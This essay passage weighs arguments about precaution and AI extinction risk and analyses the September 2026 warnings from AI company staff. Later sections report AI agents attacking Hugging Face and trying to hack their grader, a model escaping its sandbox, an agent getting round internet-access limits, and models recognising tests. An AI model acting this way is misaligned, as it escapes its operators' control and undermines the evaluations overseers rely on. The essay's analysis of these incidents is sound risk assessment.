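For AI, the first and third conditions are easy to accept, but the second is more controversial. A healthy person in a rich country may be content to wait ten years for the benefits of AI, but someone with an incurable disease may care about them more than anything else. The fourth depends on the dispute between experts, because those who think extinction from AI is science fiction will say the threat isn't realistic.

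In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the stronger versions of the precautionary principle give no guidance because there are risks on every side. Banning an insecticide may protect wildlife but expose people to malaria, so a rule against any action that might cause harm would forbid both the insecticide and the ban. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they notice some risks, often those of new things, and ignore others.

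Precautions can create new dangers. Szilard feared a German bomb, so he drafted the letter that Einstein sent to President Roosevelt in 1939. Germany never came close to building a bomb, but the American programme produced one, and nuclear weapons have threatened everyone since. Restrictions can also do harm by blocking something useful. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan give the example of encryption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The US government argued that encryption software would help criminals, so it restricted exports and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later gave up the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

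The philosopher Daniel Steel replies to Sunstein's objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015). He requires consistency, meaning that people must judge the harms a precaution might cause by the same standard of evidence as the danger it is meant to prevent. If the bare possibility of a catastrophe were enough to ban a new AI model, the bare possibility that the ban would start a war would be enough to reject the ban. People therefore have to raise the standard of evidence until it no longer rules out every option. If several options remain, Steel would choose the one with the smallest drawbacks.

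Requiring independent tests before release might meet this standard where a worldwide ban would not, because it is hard to think of a credible way for testing to cause a disaster. Steel's reply solves the problem of paralysis, but it gives no method for judging whether evidence of a danger is good enough, so two people who apply it consistently can still support different policies.

### Options that are good enough in most futures

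Lempert and his colleagues at RAND look for policies that would do reasonably well in many plausible futures. Suppose a government has three options for AI and scores each option from 0 to 100 in each of three futures.

| Policy | AI proves safe | AI is dangerous and rivals would join a halt | AI is dangerous and rivals would carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Halt development | 40 | 80 | 15 |
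| Require tests and prepare for emergencies | 85 | 60 | 50 |

If the government accepts any score of at least 50, testing and preparation is the only option that is acceptable in all three futures, although it is the best option in only one. A government that knew the probabilities might choose differently. For example, if it thought the two dangerous futures were equally likely and was more than 82% sure that AI was safe, carrying on would have the best average score.

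The philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad defend this way of choosing, called robust satisficing, in *Tough Enough?* (2022). They consider two objections. One is that people who call a future plausible may already be relying on the probabilities they say they lack. The other is that it seems odd to settle for a good enough option instead of looking for the most robust one.

Their answers draw partly on the theory of voting. One can treat each future as a voter who approves of every option that would turn out acceptably in that future. In the example, testing and preparation gets three votes and the other two policies get one each. Counting the votes doesn't require a probability for each future. But someone has to decide which futures get a vote, and splitting one future into several versions gives it more votes, much as splitting up the possibilities changed Alexander's 50%.

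The scores can also be wrong. A reader who thinks a dangerous AI system would deceive its testers might lower testing's scores in the two dangerous futures from 50 or more to 15. No option would then be acceptable in all three futures, and she would again have to ask how likely each future is.

Governments can also prepare to act later. *Radical Optionality* argues that they should focus on keeping their options open, because there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years and it is deeply uncertain what it will be able to do. Hiring people who understand AI, for example, would cost a government little if the technology proved harmless, and would be hard to do quickly in an emergency.

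### Tiny chances of vast harm

Comparing the expected harms of pausing and not pausing becomes a poor guide if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a pause would cause one death and the harm would be the loss of a hundred trillion future lives. If the pause has an even chance of preventing the harm, it saves more lives than it loses, on average, whenever the probability of the harm is above 1 in 50 trillion. Nobody can distinguish such a probability from zero, so this calculation would justify a pause after almost any warning.

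Philosophers discuss this problem as Pascal's mugging, a name Yudkowsky gave it in 2007 and Nick Bostrom used for a short dialogue in 2009. In one version, a stranger asks a woman for $10 and promises to save a million billion lives by magic. Even if she thinks there is only a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected number of lives saved is 1,000. By this calculation she should pay, though almost everyone thinks she shouldn't.

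A rule of ignoring probabilities below some level, such as one in a million, can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. A factory owner who followed this rule could release a poison in a million small doses, each with a one in ten million chance of killing someone. He would ignore every dose, although the chance of at least one death would be almost 10%.

Robin Hanson suggests that the stranger's promise should become less believable as it gets bigger. Very few people can ever decide the fate of a million billion others, so this woman is extremely unlikely to be one of them. MacAskill argues similarly that people today are unlikely to be among the most influential ever, and both arguments face the objection that people who live early may have unusual influence.

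A more practical reply is that the same act has a tiny chance of doing enormous good and a tiny chance of doing enormous harm. Giving the stranger $10 might save a million billion lives, but it might also pay for a spell that kills them. A pause in AI research could prevent a catastrophe or cause one in some unforeseen way. Unless someone has evidence that one of these outcomes is more likely, the vast numbers are no reason to act or to refrain.

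The main arguments about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities. A 1% chance of extinction is larger than many risks that people insure against. With about 8 billion people alive, it means 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Tiny probabilities can still be a problem when someone claims that a project will reduce the risk by one in a billion. Even that would save eight lives on average, but anyone judging the claim needs evidence that the project reduces the risk at all.

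### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should ignore these probabilities. In their view, a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways. She can count past cases, but no past events are similar enough to extinction caused by AI. She can reason from a tested theory, as astronomers do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Or she can rely on her own judgment, which produces what they call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at practically zero.

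They also argue that track records can't show which forecasters exaggerate rare dangers. They imagine two people forecasting events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, except that she never goes below 1% (ε). This affects only a fraction ε of the events, and on those she scores worse by about ε on average under a common logarithmic scoring rule. Her average score over all events is therefore worse by only about ε², or 0.0001, while luck makes the score on a single event vary by about 3,000 times as much. Telling the two apart would take on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million.

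The calculation is right for that mix of questions, but researchers could choose a better mix. Suppose both people forecast 1,000 events that each have a true probability of 1 in 1,000. The second forecaster would expect ten of them to happen, but typically only about one would, which would be enough to show that her forecasts were too high. Narayanan and Kapoor have a stronger argument when they say that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not carry over to AI.

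They also argue on political grounds that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who wants to restrict AI has to justify her estimate of the risk to the public. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They oppose restricting AI development because they think restrictions are likely to increase the risk.

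Aryeh Englander commented under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor could be confident that restrictions would increase it. Their test requires policies to be helpful even if the risk is negligible, and he asked whether policies shouldn't also be helpful if the risk is high. The test would exclude some sensible precautions, such as a smoke alarm, which is no use in a house with a negligible risk of fire.

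Governments also can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. In the basic case above, a government that accepts the costs and effects but decides not to pause is acting as if the probability were below 2%. The median superforecaster's estimate of 0.38% is below that threshold and the median expert's 3% is above it, so the choice depends on whom the government believes. But if a measure is equally effective and costs a hundredth as much, the threshold is 0.02%. Both estimates are far above that, so even an unreliable estimate may be enough to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against expensive measures than against cheap ones.

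Others still make the objection. In September 2026, Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compared estimates of extinction to late-night dormitory talk, though it also cautioned readers against dismissing the warnings as hype.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor made reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. In a May 2026 essay, they accept that precaution is sometimes justified, but they want a stronger justification when a government acts before any harm has occurred, restricts companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They doubt that governments can keep dangerous abilities out of circulation for more than a few months, because other developers soon catch up. They would rather strengthen society's defences, for example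 by helping hospitals find flaws in their software and by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

Narayanan (2026) writes in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their view holds "unless and until" there is a break with past trends, for example because AI begins to improve itself. In late September he saw no sign in Anthropic's data that this was close. But he also wrote that AI improving AI without people could upset the balance of control, and that regulating this process was more important and more practical than limiting computing power. He and Kapoor had opposed restrictions on AI development in 2024, but such regulation would restrict one form of it before it had done any harm.

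The OpenAI employee who wrote *Iron Makes Iron* opposes many restrictions on AI but supports laws that keep people in control of how AI companies develop new models. Such laws may be a robust choice, since people who disagree about the risk of extinction can accept them for different reasons.

### When an uneasy feeling deserves weight

Many people want caution about a technology because it feels wrong, even if they can't say why. Leon Kass, a bioethicist, defended such feelings in *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (1997), soon after scientists announced that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. He opposed cloning people and argued that repugnance sometimes expresses a wisdom that nobody can fully put into words. Few people can give an adequate argument against incest between consenting adults or eating human flesh, he wrote, yet they are right to reject both. He admitted that revulsion is not an argument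 and that people now accept some things that once disgusted them.

In the early 1970s Kass had also seriously objected to in vitro fertilisation, which has since led to the birth of millions of healthy children. Many people once felt a similar revulsion at marriages between people of different races. A feeling that arises as often about harmless things as about harmful ones is no evidence of harm. A better reason to oppose cloning people in 1997 was that Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 reconstructed eggs, a failure rate no one could justify in humans.

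Unease about a new technology may come from status quo bias, a preference for things as they are just because they are that way. In an experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, participants were given either a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. About 90% of each group kept what they had, although people who were offered a choice between the two from the start split almost evenly.

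Bostrom and Ord propose a check for status quo bias in *The Reversal Test* (2006). Their main example is a proposal to make people more intelligent. Someone who thinks this would be bad should ask whether it would be good to make people less intelligent. If she thinks that would be bad too, she has to explain why the present level is the best one, or suspect herself of the bias. She may have a good explanation, such as the risks of making the change.

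They offer a second test for people who give that explanation. Suppose a chemical in the water supply starts to lower everyone's intelligence, and people take a permanent treatment that exactly offsets it. Years later the chemical disappears, so intelligence will rise above its old level. Someone who wouldn't put the chemical back to prevent that rise can't easily claim that the higher level is bad in itself.

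The newspaper reader can apply the first test to the speed of AI progress. If she thinks both faster and slower progress would be bad, she has to explain why investors and chip factories happen to have produced the best speed. People who want slower progress and people who want faster progress both pass this test, so it can't settle their dispute.

She can also apply it to how capable AI systems should be. If she wants them to stay as capable as they are today, she might say that people have already lived with today's systems, while a fatal mistake with a stronger one could not be undone. This is a legitimate reason because it depends on a difference between making systems more capable and making them less capable. It would be weaker if developers could easily shut the stronger system down.

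Her unease deserves some weight if it passes the reversal test and if she doesn't feel the same about most new technologies, including the ones that turned out well. It deserves more if the next step would be hard to undo and waiting would do little harm. Even then, it justifies a delay only while someone looks for the reason behind it. Berg's colleagues had no proof when they questioned his experiment, but their worry concerned one step that he could postpone with little loss. Once other researchers tested for the danger and found little sign of it, the worry was no longer a good reason for strict rules.

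## The AI extinction warnings of September 2026

Hubinger gave his estimate of over 10% in reply to a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why in seven posts on X. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Five days later the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, put the number of views at 169 million, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn.

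Hubinger replied that Coxon was right about what people at Anthropic believe. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, he wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at over 10%. He thought the risk from present models was low, but he worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, or making it reliably act as people intend.

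On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) quotes the rest of his sentence: "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. On 12 September he called on the industry to slow down, though not to stop training models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed to the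 first step.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to let evaluators in too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new abilities from the public. President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins" and reports that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

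Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November. Eleven days later, its chief executive outlined a law to govern the pace of AI and announced some voluntary delays in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the main difference between the two plans is that Amodei wants limits set by law, while OpenAI wants the laboratories to agree on them among themselves.

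### Four kinds of statement

News reports ran these remarks together as "the warnings", but they make different kinds of claim.

| Statement | Kind |
|---|---|
| Hubinger: over 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade | His own credence |
| Coxon: the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Report of colleagues' beliefs |
| Coxon: AI systems will soon be able to hack anything | Prediction |
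| Amodei: within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the internet | Prediction |
| Coxon: a temporary ban on improving AI may be necessary | Policy demand |
| Amodei: companies must slow the pace of improvement | Policy demand |

Coxon was a good source on what his colleagues believed, since he had worked at both companies, and Hubinger and Amodei largely backed him up. But the AI Impacts surveys had already found that about half of the researchers who responded gave extinction or a similar disaster at least a 10% chance. Someone who knew this learned mainly that Anthropic's staff are at least as worried as other researchers. Coxon also wrote only that AI "could" kill everyone, which is compatible with a probability of 1% or 50%. Samrat X and Sharma mistakenly attribute Hubinger's 10% estimate to Coxon, which makes one man's estimate sound like a whistleblower's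 inside information.

Hinton's remark adds even less information. In 2024 he had already put the risk at 10 to 20% over the next three decades, so anyone who followed him could have predicted he would not object to Hubinger's figure.

The predictions are useful because people can check them. Amodei's prediction covers the period to September 2027. It was about what a swarm with similar aims and greater abilities could do, so the internet's survival won't prove him wrong. A fairer test would be whether independent testers find by that date that AI agents can seize and hold a large simulated network.

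A policy demand shows what the speaker wants. Coxon's fears justify the ban he demands only if the ban would work and its downsides are acceptable. Amodei shares many of those fears but considers a full stop both infeasible and undesirable.

### The critics' case

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but objects that they offered nothing to support their claims (Ball 2026, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*). When CNN asked Coxon how AI might cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which had been in the news for weeks. Ball says he could have made up that story himself without any inside knowledge. He also says Hubinger's 10% seemed "plucked out of thin air".

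The complaint about Coxon is hard to answer, because if his main evidence is public, his audience can judge it without him. But he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that models' awareness of being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them, which is closer to inside knowledge. Ball's complaint about the number is weaker, because a guess can still express a degree of belief, though an unstable one.

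In Prospect, the linguist Emily Bender complains that journalists believe people from the industry, whether they promise wonders or disasters, but ignore other critics or confine them to a "sceptics box". She wants many kinds of expertise. Her criticism applies here because Coxon's work on training models taught him little about how governments, armies or hospitals would respond to a dangerous one. Gary Marcus had also argued that some of Coxon's claims lay outside his field. But nobody else is an expert on extinction by AI either, so the objection should also reduce a reader's confidence in those who offer reassurance.

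Paris Marx, who hosts a podcast critical of the technology industry, says the story resembles the plot of a science fiction film and doubts that the industry can be trusted to describe its own future. The resemblance may explain why the story spreads, but it is weak evidence that the story is false, since trips to the moon were once science fiction too.

Many critics add that warning that a product might end civilisation also advertises its power, which may impress investors more than the danger worries them. In a 2021 essay, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel used the term "criti-hype" for a related habit, in which critics repeat a company's inflated claims about its product without checking whether it works, and merely call it terrible instead of wonderful. His targets included critics of social media who credited its owners with enormous power over people's behaviour, much as those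 companies did when they sold advertisements.

Vinsel's idea is useful because it splits a warning into the claim that AI will become extremely powerful and the claim that people will fail to control it. Someone who hears the warning may accept the first claim without noticing, because all the argument is about the second. But a warning that flatters a product can still be true. The physicists who warned of atomic bombs were right, even though their warnings also made the bombs sound powerful.

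Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei is a poor choice to set the pace of AI development, even if he is completely sincere about the danger. Anthropic was leading the race and about to sell shares when he called for a slowdown, and the leader loses less than its rivals when everyone slows down together.

### Replies to the marketing theory

The newsletter Big Technology argues that the warnings made poor advertising, because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations. The newsletter does not side with those who are alarmed, since it calls the risk of extinction completely unquantifiable.

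This reply is weaker than it looked in September. Anthropic went public two months later in a record-breaking offering, although the shares later dipped below the offering price of $83. The warnings evidently didn't ruin the offering, but they may still have cost the company money, since nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without them.

How long Altman and Amodei have held these beliefs is better evidence of their sincerity. Altman wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since 2016, years before he co-founded Anthropic. Neither man could have invented these worries to sell shares in 2026, though they may have chosen when to repeat them.

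The same history makes the warnings less informative about the danger, because a belief someone already held in 2015 did not come from anything a laboratory saw in 2026. The change since 2015 is that Amodei now wants to slow down. He writes that slowing down made little sense to him in 2023 because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about safety. Anyone can examine his stated reasons for changing his mind.

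### Marketing, error or insight

There are at least three ways to explain why someone inside an AI company says that the risk of extinction is around 10%:

- Strategic speech: he says it because it benefits him or his company, whatever he believes.
- Sincere error: he believes it, but the evidence doesn't support it.
- Sincere and correct belief: he believes it, and a careful judge with all the evidence would agree.

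Suppose a reader starts by giving these 40%, 40% and 20%. She then learns that the speaker has made a sacrifice, such as giving up money, which she thinks is four times as likely if he is sincere as if he is not. She multiplies each starting figure by its relative likelihood (1, 4 and 4) and divides each result by the total, 0.4 + 1.6 + 0.8 = 2.8. All the numbers here are illustrative.

| Explanation | Before | After one costly act | After many |
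|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic speech | 40% | 14% | near 0% |
| Sincere error | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| Sincere and correct | 20% | 29% | 33% |

The costly act is strong evidence against marketing, but error is still twice as likely as insight, because people make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs as readily as for true ones. Even if she hears about enough sacrifices to rule out marketing entirely, the probability of "sincere and correct" can't rise above a third.

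The effect on her estimate of the danger is smaller still. Suppose she would put the risk of extinction at 10% if the speaker is right and at 1% otherwise. Her overall estimate is 2.8% before the costly act (0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1%) and 3.6% after it. Even complete proof of sincerity would raise it only to 4%. She allows 1% because the danger can be real even if the speaker is cynical or mistaken. Samrat X and Sharma describe a camp that thinks the AI bosses may be trying to fool everyone and that AI may also kill everyone.

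### How much the sacrifices cost

Coxon's resignation is fairly good evidence that he was sincere. He had been at Anthropic for four months, and its staff get their first shares after six. If he had waited until early November, he would have owned shares when the company listed them. Waiting was easy, and a man who mainly wanted money would probably have waited. He also kept his shares in OpenAI, and his posts could have lowered their value.

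Coxon also gained something by resigning. Big Technology mentions the podcast appearances, book deals and campaign jobs that await people who speak out against AI companies. An ambitious person might have given up the shares for that, but few people who resign can count on 169 million views. The resignation may justify the factor of four for Coxon, but it is much weaker evidence about the motives of Altman or Amodei, who gave up nothing when he left. It is also not evidence of misconduct, since Coxon feared that Anthropic would compromise safety to stay ahead but told Mills that he had not seen it do so.

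OpenAI's pauses are harder to interpret. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed environment used for testing. In September OpenAI also paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, which it said came "at a real competitive cost" (quoted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*). That pause followed further incidents. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, one agent got round OpenAI's limits on internet access and used a public chatbot, which leaked users' images. Other incidents involved unauthorised access to government websites.

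A company whose software breaks into government websites has good reason to switch it off, even if its managers dismiss the risk of extinction, because they would fear lawsuits, regulators and angry customers. OpenAI was also short of computing power at the time. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using its latest model. A company short of computing power loses less by pausing training, since it can use the chips to serve customers. So the pauses are decent evidence that OpenAI took the incidents seriously, but weak evidence of what its leaders believe about extinction.

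Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* quotes Amodei as saying that no incident prompted the delay. If so, the delay is a better signal than OpenAI's pauses, because Anthropic was not responding to an accident. Amodei also says the delay gave staff time to find and fix over 18,000 security problems.

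The blog Tech Trenches gives several reasons to discount it in *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside Anthropic can check either date. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a model by more than a month to guard it better against theft, which also protects the company's property. Its existing products came out as usual. Its shares rose by 7 or 8% on the morning of the announcement, so investors did not treat six weeks as a serious loss. Tech Trenches admits that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which may explain the rise.

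A company probably loses more by withholding a finished model than by starting the next one late. Amodei says that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. In November the company also had some newer models on hold until it could improve the software that detects misuse. A lead in this market is very valuable, so an insincere company would have been reluctant to give one up. But Anthropic may have been worried about criminals using the models for hacking, which a company can worry about without fearing extinction.

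The smallest of these sacrifices is Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85, and he thinks the driver should stop.

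The promise to wait 14 days is hardly evidence of whether a company sincerely believes in a serious risk of extinction, because a sincere company is about as likely to make it as a cynical one. A sincere company that expects its rivals to carry on may decide that a long wait of its own would only lose it the lead. The offer to admit evaluators was a stronger signal, but the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the companies have not given evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

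If the reader gives these corporate acts a factor of 1.5 instead of four, her figures for the executives become about 31% for strategic speech, 46% for sincere error and 23% for sincere and correct claims.

### What happened at Hugging Face

To separate error from insight, she has to look at AI itself. The most important new evidence is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI was testing agents' hacking skills when hundreds of them worked together to break into the company, which nobody had asked them to attack. By Amodei's account, some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and they tried to hack the "grader" scoring their performance.

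Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who explains the incident less dramatically, as a failure of ordinary security. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. People could have shut the agents down at any time if they had been paying attention.

Both accounts can be true. Mitchell explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked a stranger's computers. The incident shows that current agents can pursue a goal in ways their operators never intended, that large numbers of them can cooperate in doing so, and that a leading company can fail to notice in time. The agents were trying to do well in a test, and the incident doesn't show that they wanted to hurt anyone or would have resisted being switched off.

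Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* reports similar trouble at Anthropic, whose models got out of test environments and into real computer systems on three occasions, again with safeguards off and tests badly configured. This makes it harder to blame one careless company, but the whole industry may still be careless, which better habits could fix.

Amodei goes further, saying that a swarm with the same aims and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe. This assumes that developers won't correct the aims before the abilities arrive. If AI is hard to control, incidents like this one should keep happening as models improve. If it isn't, a few should still happen while companies learn, and then stop. One summer is too short to tell which is true with much confidence. A reader might reasonably judge the incident twice as likely if AI is hard to control as if it isn't,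 and raise that factor if similar attacks continue after the companies have had a year to fix their tests.

### Abilities and arguments

Measuring what AI can do answers part of Vinsel's complaint, because it tests the claim that AI is powerful separately from the claim that it is dangerous. In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. At that rate, two years of progress takes about one, and safety researchers have about half as long to prepare unless AI speeds up their work as well. But a doubling is much less than a runaway process. Amodei says that AI can't yet build its successors without people, though he thinks it may be able to soon.

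Coxon's remarks about models that know when they are being tested bear more directly on control. Suppose a safe model behaves well in 95% of tests and a dangerous one in 40%. A passed test then favours safety by a likelihood ratio of about 2.4. If the dangerous model can recognise most tests and behaves well in 90% of them, the ratio drops to about 1.06. Good test results, the main reassurance companies can offer, have therefore become weaker evidence of safety, though this doesn't make any model dangerous.

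Hubinger's most informative sentence was probably the one about having no plan. He leads Anthropic's alignment team, so the question is in his field, and the answer embarrasses his employer. He would have been much less likely to write it if his team had a method that worked, so it is evidence that nobody at Anthropic knows how to control a superintelligence. But engineers often solve problems shortly before they have to, and they may never build a superintelligence. His 10% depends on all of this and on how an out-of-control AI would behave, where his job gives him less of an advantage.

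Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution" a few days before Coxon resigned. His warning was not a response to Coxon's posts, so it is more independent than the replies that followed them. But he had probably seen many of the same trends as Coxon, so his warning should not count as entirely separate evidence. Amodei's essay and the attack on Hugging Face should not count as entirely separate from each other either, because the attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for writing the essay.

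### Three readers

In June 2026, three people might have put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at 0.1%, 2% and 20%. Each can split her estimate into two parts: the chance that people build very capable AI and lose control of it, and the chance that this leads to extinction. This leaves out people who use AI to kill on purpose. The news since June bears almost entirely on the first part.

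A reader who already expected incidents like the one at Hugging Face, and who knew that many insiders were worried, might give all the evidence since June a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. A surprised reader might give it 3, multiplying 2 for the attack by 1.5 for METR's finding, the problem with tests and Hubinger's admission combined. As before, these figures are illustrative.

| Estimate in June | Chance of losing control | Chance of extinction if so | With a ratio of 1.2 | With a ratio of 3 | If she became certain of losing control |
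|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 0.12% | 0.27% | 2% |
| 2% | 20% | 10% | 2.3% | 4.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 22% | 33% | 50% |

For the second reader, a ratio of 3 raises the odds of losing control from 1:4 to 3:4, or 43%, and 10% of that is 4.3%. The third reader probably belongs in the column for 1.2. People as worried as she is usually expected AI agents to misbehave, and if she expected such an attack no matter how hard AI is to control, it should hardly change her estimate. The first reader may belong in the column for 3 if her estimate was low because she thought AI systems only do what people tell them. If it was low because she was relying on companies to fix early mistakes, the attack gives her less reason to change it.

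Raising the ratio from 1.2 to 3 multiplies a reader's estimate by at most 2.3. The chance of extinction after a loss of control matters far more, because the first and third readers' figures for it differ by a factor of 25. Hardly anything that happened between June and December was evidence about that chance. Even if more attacks like the one in July made the first reader certain that people will lose control, her estimate of extinction would be only 2%, compared with Hubinger's 10%. To persuade her, he would have to explain how such a system could kill everyone and why people would be unable to stop it. He and Coxon say little about either in their posts. Amodei describes a captured internet, which might cost hundreds of billions of dollars but which humanity would survive.
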